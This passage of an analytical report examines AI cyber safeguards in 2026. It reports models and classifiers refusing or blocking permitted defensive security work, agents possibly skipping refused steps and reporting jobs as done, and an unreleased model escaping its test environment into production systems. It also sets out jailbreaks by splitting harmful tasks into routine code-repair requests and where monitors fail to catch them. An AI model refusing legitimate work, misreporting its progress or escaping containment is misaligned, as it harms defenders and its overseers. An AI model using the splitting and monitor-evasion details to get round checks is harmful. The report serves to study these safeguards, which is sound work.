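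Other motives may have contributed. Semafor linked the controls to fears that China could gain access to the model or copy it. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had pressed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of them had ties to China. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the earlier clashes had anything to do with the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

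Amazon's motives are less clear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company. As a cloud provider, it also has to defend its own systems and its customers'. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models, and it is unclear whether he expected the government to act against only one.

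Reports that the NSA confirmed the bypass go further than the evidence behind them. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the published account doesn't identify the agency or include the results. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. This implies that the NSA thought there was something left to fix, but it doesn't show whether the technique gave attackers anything they didn't already have.

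TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* describes an authorised exercise in which Mythos reportedly broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The account is third-hand, having passed from the NSA's director through Senator Mark Warner to The Economist. If the account is accurate, it helps explain the alarm in Washington. But the exercise showed what Mythos could do when the NSA let it attack, so it is no evidence that anyone had defeated the safeguards on Fable 5.

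### The defenders' objection

Within three days of the shutdown, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. Axios later counted nearly 150 signatures. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) listed Moussouris, Chris Wysopal of Veracode and Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos, among the signatories. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that other signatories worked at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

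The letter's signatories argued mainly that the technique allowed only secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability. They noted that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could do the same, as SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported. Anthropic's retests later supported this claim.

The signatories' broader claim is weaker. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. For exploit development, this is hard to reconcile with the tests published that spring, in which Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models and somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5.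 The signatories were right about what the researchers had obtained, but they were too dismissive of what the safeguards were protecting.

Most of the signatories hadn't seen the report. Moussouris wrote that colleagues had joined her before reading it because they were sure nothing in it could justify taking the models away from defenders. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what Amazon had found, though it does show how much defenders valued the tool. Many signatories also work for companies that sell security products or use such models to protect their own products, so they had a practical interest in getting the model back.

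Moussouris had more relevant experience than most participants. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her company does make money by helping organisations manage vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but this has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

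Moussouris's experience with earlier export controls shaped her argument. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added rules on "intrusion software". The broad wording also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. Moussouris was part of the American group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. She expected controls on Fable 5 to hinder defenders in the same way, while attackers carried on with open-weight and foreign models.

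### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but according to Herrera and Nolan the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. After CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes, Anthropic made more. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

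The main change was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic wrote that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is compatible with the agency's earlier dissatisfaction, since safeguards can be strong overall and still miss one technique.

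In exchange, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Even a small increase would affect a lot of people, because repair is so common. If programmers sent a service a million repair requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 200, then 5,000 pieces of honest work a day would go to a weaker model. (These numbers are invented.)

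Before the fix, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day, and that most of the organisations affected would never qualify for Mythos 5.

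The episode illustrates in practice the theoretical problem with filtering ordinary requests. Once someone has identified a common request as a way to get forbidden help, a developer can train a classifier to stop it, but the classifier then also stops some of the people who make that request for honest reasons. Sun and colleagues' calculation showed that a defender does best to block the necessary step that the fewest honest people need, whereas a great many honest people need code fixed. The 99% figure covers only one reported technique, so it isn't an estimate of how often the safeguards would stop someone who looked for another ordinary task that reveals the same information.

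The block may not have withheld much from an attacker using the code in Amazon's report, either. Anthropic sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and its own retests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The new classifier helps only when the code contains flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and the wording of the request or a quick look at the code is unlikely to show whether it does.

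Anthropic has since lifted part of the restriction. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so a user can now ask openly for the kind of review that Fable 5 refused. This makes the June shutdown look excessive in hindsight, at least as a response to the code review. But rival models also improved over the summer, and by Anthropic's reasoning that alone would have made the same help less dangerous to give.

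### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the finding was serious. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

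The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts |
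| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One technique that works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce a working attack | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for instance, a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

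Anthropic's Log4Shell example illustrates the first axis. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored above zero. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the model's output brings no capability gain. A severity score therefore needs a date, and another company's release can make it obsolete.

Amazon's technique shows how much the final level depends on that axis. It would score highly for discoverability, since newspapers printed the wording, and getting the model to find and fix the flaws took almost no skill. But if the assessors relied on Anthropic's retests, the capability gain would be zero and so would the final level. If they asked what the technique might have found in harder code, they could reach a very different result. The draft has assessors rate how much a successful jailbreak helps the attacker,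 but it doesn't specify whether to judge that by the examples in a report or by everything the technique could unlock.

The comparison with other tools also creates an awkward incentive, because the baseline includes other publicly available AI models. One company's weak safeguards make its competitors' jailbreaks look less serious, so each developer could use the others' models to play down its own jailbreaks. Comparing against only open-weight models and conventional tools would avoid this, because attackers will have those whatever any one company does.

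Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it set up a programme for researchers to report what they find. It doesn't appear to have published a revised scale since.

Splitting is difficult to score on this scale. Each part of a split task may be something any model would provide, and so score zero for capability gain, even though the assembled result could be well beyond what the attacker could otherwise build. The draft lets assessors raise the level when several jailbreaks are much worse in combination. But they would first have to know that the parts belong together, and they couldn't learn that from a report about one harmless-looking request.

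## Refusal studies: what stricter filters cost programmers and defenders

Stricter filters also block honest people, which Anthropic accepted when it added a classifier after the June dispute. The effect is hard to measure because developers test mostly with harmful requests. For example, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's evasion tests does not measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

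### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each exchange was one request and one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused about one request in eight, even though all the students were taking part in a sanctioned exercise.

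| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an attack word / without one | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a stated authorisation / without one | 21.8% / 11.6% |

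The models refused requests containing one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times as often as other requests. But the published rates imply that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests with none of these words. By those rates, only 118 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, and the models refused 36 of them, along with 255 of the other requests.

Campbell and colleagues found further evidence that the models were reacting to more than vocabulary. They trained programs to predict refusals and scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a stated authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have been refusing requests that resembled harmful ones in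 substance, which is harder to fix because so much defensive work does resemble an attack.

The labels behind these percentages are rough, because a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", are good evidence of a refusal. Others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are warnings that are common in useful security advice. This may partly explain the surprising result for hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. Few kinds of security work sound less threatening, but a helpful answer will often mention what attackers could do with the old settings.

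Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had labelled 50% of them as refusals and the researchers labelled 35%, and the two sets of labels matched on 80% of the answers. So 35 of the program's 100 refusals weren't refusals, and it had missed 5 others.

Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds, but the overall rate may be about right. If the same errors occurred throughout the full set, about 100 of the 291 recorded refusals would be false, and the program would have missed about as many real ones. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on five missed cases in a sample that seems to have been weighted towards refusals. The rates for separate tasks are even less reliable, because the errors probably cluster where helpful answers contain warnings. Some of the groups may also be small, since a rate of 43.8% could mean seven refusals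 in 16 requests, although it could also mean 14 in 32.

The study can't show how much the refusals hurt anyone. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student who met a refusal could reword the request, ask another model or do the work by hand.

### Does stating an authorisation backfire?

The models refused requests nearly twice as often when the student mentioned being authorised. When the request also contained an attack word, the refusal rate rose to 50%. But judging by the published percentages, there were only ten such requests, and the models refused five.

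Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because people use false ones in jailbreaks. A simpler explanation is that people mention permission when their request sounds alarming, and rarely do so for routine tasks such as reading a log file. The researchers counted terms such as "pentest" and "CTF" (capture the flag, a hacking contest) as signs of authorisation, which makes this explanation more plausible because both terms often refer to offensive work.

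The researchers had a language model remove the authorisation and keep the technical request, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the task. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the tasks stayed the same, but the drop is only about ten requests. The researchers also describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they resubmitted only those, the refusal rate could hardly have risen, and some of the fall could be chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. They could have measured this effect by resubmitting the requests with their original wording.

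The opposite happened in later cases, such as when Gemini accepted an attacker's story about a hacking contest. The effect in the competition data is therefore probably specific to particular models from 2024. Counting a claim of authorisation against the user makes sense only if attackers make such claims more often than honest people do.

### What a session rate leaves out

Campbell and colleagues tested refusals trained into the models themselves, while most complaints in 2026 were about the separate classifiers around newer models. The main public figure for these classifiers comes from Anthropic, which said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking.

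The reported rate is also an average over all users. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 sessions belong to security staff, and that the safeguards interrupt 90% of those and 1% of the rest. That makes 1,800 plus 980 interrupted sessions, or 2.8% of the total. A company could truthfully report a rate well under 5% while the product was close to useless for one profession. A per-session rate also treats a long job interrupted twenty times the same as one interrupted once, and it leaves out security users who have given up on the model.

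Early reports suggest that stricter filters have caught routine defensive work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one expert's initial test, but by Anthropic's published categories, incident response and log analysis are benign, and any blocks there are likely to be false positives.

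The same safeguards kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. When the model returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes this impression to the classifier, which was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and says the model itself hadn't changed.

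### Blocks on work outside security

Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides the clearest measurement of how much cyber safeguards reduce performance on other technical work. Its 66 tasks emphasise computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics processor performance. Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, and according to a footnote to the launch announcement, quoted by paddo, the difference comes from tasks on which the cyber safeguards intervened.

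A loss of 5.1 points means the safeguards affected at least about 5% of the attempts, since an affected attempt can lose at most full credit for its task. If the safeguards had intervened at random and every affected attempt had failed, the share would be about 8%. The standard error is up to 2 points for each model, so neither estimate is precise. According to the footnote, the test also used earlier, less precise safeguards, and customers probably lost less.

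Paddo writes that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity. Anthropic's description doesn't quite establish that, but the subjects it lists are far from hacking. An engineer tuning code for a graphics processor works with memory at a low level, as an exploit developer does, and that similarity may have triggered the classifier. Blocks of this kind take help away from honest users without hindering attackers.

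A fallback can also leave an honest user more exposed to other people's attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with its safeguards on, so some requests went to weaker models, as they would for customers. In one test, paddo reports, 64% of requests were rerouted this way, and every successful attack was on an answer from the fallback model, with none on the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1. Because the attacks were staged, the classifier would be expected to react often, and the requests it rerouted may have been the hardest to resist. Even so, a programmer whose harmless session falls back to Opus 4.8 gets a less capable model that is also easier to attack.

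### Refusals in the middle of an incident

Delay matters most when an attacker is already inside the network. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes such a delay at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested with its safeguards removed escaped its test environment and broke into the company's production systems. The staff's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, so they switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. It did the analysis, but the switch delayed their response.

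Bianco doesn't say by how long. He points out that Hugging Face runs open-weight models as its business and could switch at short notice, whereas most security teams can't. He advises recording how often a model refuses and having a replacement ready before an emergency. A security team that kept such a record would also learn how often the safeguards interrupt its own kind of work, which it can't learn from a developer's average.

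Switching models may be easier than Bianco suggests when the job is ordinary code. After Claude Code's safeguards stopped a one-line security fix, the engineer behind techtipsy turned to GLM 5.3 on a European hosting service and used it to prove that the flaw existed, repair it and confirm that the repair worked. Switching is harder when the job involves evidence from a break-in, which may contain customers' data and stolen passwords that a company can't send to a host it hasn't vetted.

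Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage as defenders hand work to autonomous agents. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may skip the refused step and report the job as done. The researchers give no evidence that this happens, and a well-designed agent could pass the step to another model or to a person. Their concern is more convincing for teams that haven't tested what their agents do after a refusal.

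A block can occasionally be useful to defenders. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* points out that a block may be a sign of a flaw they can act on.

### Who bears the cost

Campbell and colleagues and Bianco both argue that refusals burden defenders without stopping attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is right only where such a model does the job equally well, in which case the block protects nobody and a defender loses the time it takes to switch. If the guarded model is much better than the alternatives, a defender loses valuable help, but so does an attacker who can't get round the block.

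The complaint is therefore strongest for work such as malware analysis. Kimi K3 had matched the best human analysts on small reverse-engineering exercises, and Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning generally. The complaint is weaker for exploit development, where closed models kept a larger lead for longer. Whatever the task, most blocks fall on honest users, including defenders, because they far outnumber attackers.

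thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that critics are making the wrong comparison. Anthropic was never going to offer the unrestricted Mythos 5 to everyone, so the alternative to a model that falls back to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time was Opus 4.8 all the time. Most users are clearly better off with Fable 5 on that comparison. It is a good defence of releasing the model with strict safeguards, but it doesn't justify any particular block, since Anthropic could have released the same model with a more accurate classifier once it had one. A security specialist who falls back in nearly every session also gains very little from the release.

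Customers can also compare Fable with other companies' models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic can therefore lose business when its safeguards interrupt legitimate work, which gives it a commercial reason to reduce false positives, but also to accept somewhat more risk. If interruptions fell, outsiders would find it hard to tell which of the two had happened.

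### Fewer blocks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

A developer can reduce blocking by changing its rules or by enforcing the same rules more accurately. Anthropic did both with Fable 5.1 in September. It changed its rules to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and it reported fewer blocks on secure coding, patching and incident response, which its rules already allowed.

To measure the second improvement, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's safeguards also flagged every example in Anthropic's collection of harmful requests. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, so the classifier's greater accuracy may have reduced interruptions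 less than it could have.

Fable 5.2 continued the trend in November. Besides the 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks, Pogorelec reported falls of about 40% in biology and 55% overall, compared with Fable 5.1 in early tests. If nearly all the blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of them before the change. The main prohibitions stayed in place, so the reduction probably came more from better accuracy than from looser rules. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

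A better classifier can avoid the trade-off, in the sense that it lowers false positives without letting more harmful requests through. For example, attackers gain nothing when a classifier stops mistaking a physics simulation for hacking.

It can do so only until the obvious mistakes run out. As they do, more of the remaining blocks will involve requests that a defender and an attacker would word identically. To reduce those, Anthropic would have to move the threshold, change the rule or find out more about the user. Percentage reductions don't show how close Fable 5.2 is to that point, because they don't show which kinds of requests are still blocked.

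The claim that protection is unchanged is harder to support when tasks are split. A wide safety margin catches some harmless-looking parts of a split task by accident, while a narrower one lets those parts reach the strongest model. A test that sends whole harmful requests, plain or disguised, wouldn't detect this difference. According to paddo, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs never got Fable 5.1 alone to produce an exploit that worked, despite sending 6,500 requests in 74 hours of testing. It did obtain four exploits, each time by also using a second, weaker model. Repeating that exercise on Fable 5.2 with the same time and number of requests would test its protection against splitting much better than counting blocked requests.

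## Trials of monitoring and verified access: judging the user instead of the request

When attackers and honest programmers send a model the same words, the model's developer needs more information about the user to tell them apart. The two main ways to get it are stateful monitoring, which records a user's earlier requests and judges them together, and verified access, which checks a person's identity and work in advance and loosens restrictions for those who pass.

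### How much a memory of earlier requests helps

Researchers often score a monitor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen attacker a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest user. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Brown and colleagues, who measured how much refused help a user can recover by splitting a request, also tested whether a monitor could detect the splitting. The monitor had to distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models answer freely. The researchers trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight filter, on a fifth of the requests. The same model had written both the training and test requests, which favoured the defender.

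With a memory added, the system kept up to 30 requests for each user, the ones that had looked most suspicious individually. A model then read them together and judged the user. The larger model in the table is Llama-3-70B.

| Monitor | What it judges | AUC on split requests |
|---|---|---|
| Small filter, off the shelf | One request | 0.60 |
| Small filter, trained on split requests | One request | 0.76 |
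| Trained small filter with memory | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Larger model | One request | 0.71 |
| Larger model with memory | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

The off-the-shelf filter did little better than guessing. Training helped, but the trained filter was still much better at recognising jailbreaks (AUC 0.89).

The memory accounts for only part of the difference between 0.76 and 0.86, because the model changed too. Adding the memory raised the larger model's score by 0.15 but the small filter's by only 0.03, so a record of earlier requests seems to help much more when it is given to a capable model.

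The users in this test were simulated, with 10 to 400 requests each. If half of a 400-request history is harmful, the monitor has about 200 harmful requests to work with. The attack experiments allowed at most twelve requests per question, so someone who splits a single job would leave much less evidence. The harmful questions were also mostly about biology, so the scores may not carry over to programming.

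An AUC doesn't show how many honest users a monitor would flag. Suppose the scores of attackers and honest users follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts flagging 1% of honest users. A monitor with an AUC of 0.60 would then catch about 2% of attackers. At 0.76 it would catch about 9%, at 0.86 about 21%, and at 0.95 about 50%. If there were one attacker for every 10,000 honest users, the monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would flag about 470 honest users for each attacker it caught. That many false flags would make it hard to justify banning accounts, but the developer could apply a stricter classifier to flagged accounts, as OpenAI does with accounts it assesses as higher risk.

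Brown and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose significantly for every classifier they tried when most of an attacker's requests were harmless. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent ones made the monitor more robust but didn't solve the problem.

### Raising the alarm in time

An alarm can be correct but come too late to prevent harm. Once an agent has copied a company's data to an attacker's server, nobody can take it back, and closing the account protects only later victims. But raising the alarm too early may stop work that would have stayed harmless.

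Pramod and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark around this problem. It has about 6,200 records of an AI agent interacting with a user and simulated tools. In 582 of them, the agent completes a harmful task that the user has split up. Other records add unrelated harmless requests, show the agent refusing, or involve prompt injection.

Each completed harmful task has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall aim. In one record, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls within the window. The median window for split tasks is ten messages long.

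The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. The table shows how four of them did on split tasks, all using the open-weight model Gemma 4. In the last two columns, each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless records.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
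| The combined purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that another model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Most of these monitors detected nearly all the harmful tasks, but even the best raised its first alarm at the right time in only half of them. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test records. When they set thresholds beforehand using separate records, the timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

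Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. Some came on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in 1 of 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet. But the scoring also penalises alarms that a developer might want. The monitor that judged the combined purpose often raised the alarm at the user's message just before the agent acted, which is a good moment to refuse. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as on time raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 points, so the monitors' timing was better than the table suggests.

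Refusals caused another kind of early alarm. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of records where the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a refused request may be useful evidence for a monitor that judges users, as with the Russian-speaking operator who asked for building-block code after a refusal.

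The benchmark is a weaker test of memory than its high scores suggest. A monitor that judged one message at a time already had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for Brown and colleagues' off-the-shelf filter. The parts of these tasks evidently reveal more of the overall purpose, probably because the monitor reads what the agent says and does as well as what the user asks. Each task also fits in one transcript, so no monitor had to connect separate conversations.

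Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' replies and the simulated tools' output, and AI models marked where each harm window opened. When two models marked the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

A harm window is harder to apply when a model only writes code. If the user runs the code elsewhere, the developer can't see when the window closes. The last chance to intervene is then when the user requests the final missing part. If that part is an ordinary bug fix, nothing in the conversation shows that it is the last one.

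### Identity and other companies' users

Brown and colleagues assume that the service can trace every request to one person. They acknowledge that attackers may use several accounts, as the ScopeCreep developer did, and the assumption also fails when attackers use stolen accounts.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across several sessions and accounts. The company therefore wants to compare activity between accounts as well as within them. This may work well for a campaign like the one it detected in 2025, whose volume and speed exposed it, but a few ordinary coding requests from separate accounts offer much less to compare.

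No provider can see what a user asks of another provider's models, either, so each company may have an incomplete history that looks harmless.

The companies share some information about threats. Anthropic gave details of the 2025 campaign to industry partners, and OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among its collaborations. But neither appears to have publicly described a way to connect one person's requests across services.

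To combine users' histories, providers would need a common way to identify users, and each would have to disclose something about its customers' work. They could share less by exchanging only the identities of people they had banned for serious misuse. That would miss anyone whose requests to each company looked innocent, and a researcher banned by mistake could lose access everywhere. Even complete sharing would not cover requests to open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines.

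### Keeping records without reading them

Monitoring a user's history also requires storing it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how the company handles stored conversations with its Fable and Mythos models. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can examine it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

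The 30-day rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But it overrode agreements that had promised businesses zero retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Many companies in regulated industries found it hard to use a model on those terms, and The Stack reported that the policy put off some enterprise customers. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, but it lets approved customers exclude their content.

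Both companies have since tried to monitor related requests without holding the text themselves. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software examines related requests together, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys only the customer has. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule.

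Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Records can stay in the customer's cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.

The two systems differ most clearly in who receives the alarm. Anthropic's system alerts the customer's own security staff. This suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model, because its staff can check what the activity was for. If the organisation itself were the attacker, the alarm would go to the attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations. OpenAI receives a signal that it can use to act against an account, but without the conversation its staff may struggle to tell an authorised test from a crime. The customer can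 choose to share the evidence, and an honest customer has more reason to do so.

Neither announcement gives a detection rate, so it isn't clear how much the added privacy reduces accuracy. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which left it with less history to check for those customers.

### Who qualifies for verified access

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a small group, about 40 organisations in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI took a more open approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. Users could apply for several levels of access, and the highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks.

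Anthropic has since moved much closer to that approach. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Anthropic says every tier of the Cyber Verification Program has included recent Mythos models since October. An independent researcher who qualifies for the lowest tier can now use Mythos 5.2 on a paid personal plan, but the safeguards on more offensive work remain.

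The table compares what the two companies offer and ask for.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo identity document and possibly a live selfie, or proof of the business; a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
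| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Offensive testing of critical infrastructure | The same security controls, authority to test such systems, joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity checks and, for individuals, a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Approval of the organisation and its intended use; separate approval for the newest cyber model |

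OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the user's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, does the verification. A user who won't buy a hardware key can keep using ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme by default. In an early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, it said that organisations with zero retention weren't currently eligible. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join without data retention, provided they use the programme only for internal work. Anthropic then relies much more on having vetted the customer properly. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

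Approval can unlock a lot or almost nothing, depending on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
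| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still declined nearly all of these requests because of its refusal training. The test measures whether a model responds, so 95% isn't the success rate of the resulting attacks. The test also leaves out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for. It does show how much depends on the decision to admit someone to Red.

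### Delay, exclusion and refusals after approval

The scheme's users have complained about waiting, who gets in, and refusals that continue after approval. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own pages, which confirm that these problems occur but give little idea of how often.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says they currently take longer because of high demand. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Even the two-day target for Defense Access would be too slow for a security team that applied after discovering an intruder, so teams have to apply before an incident.

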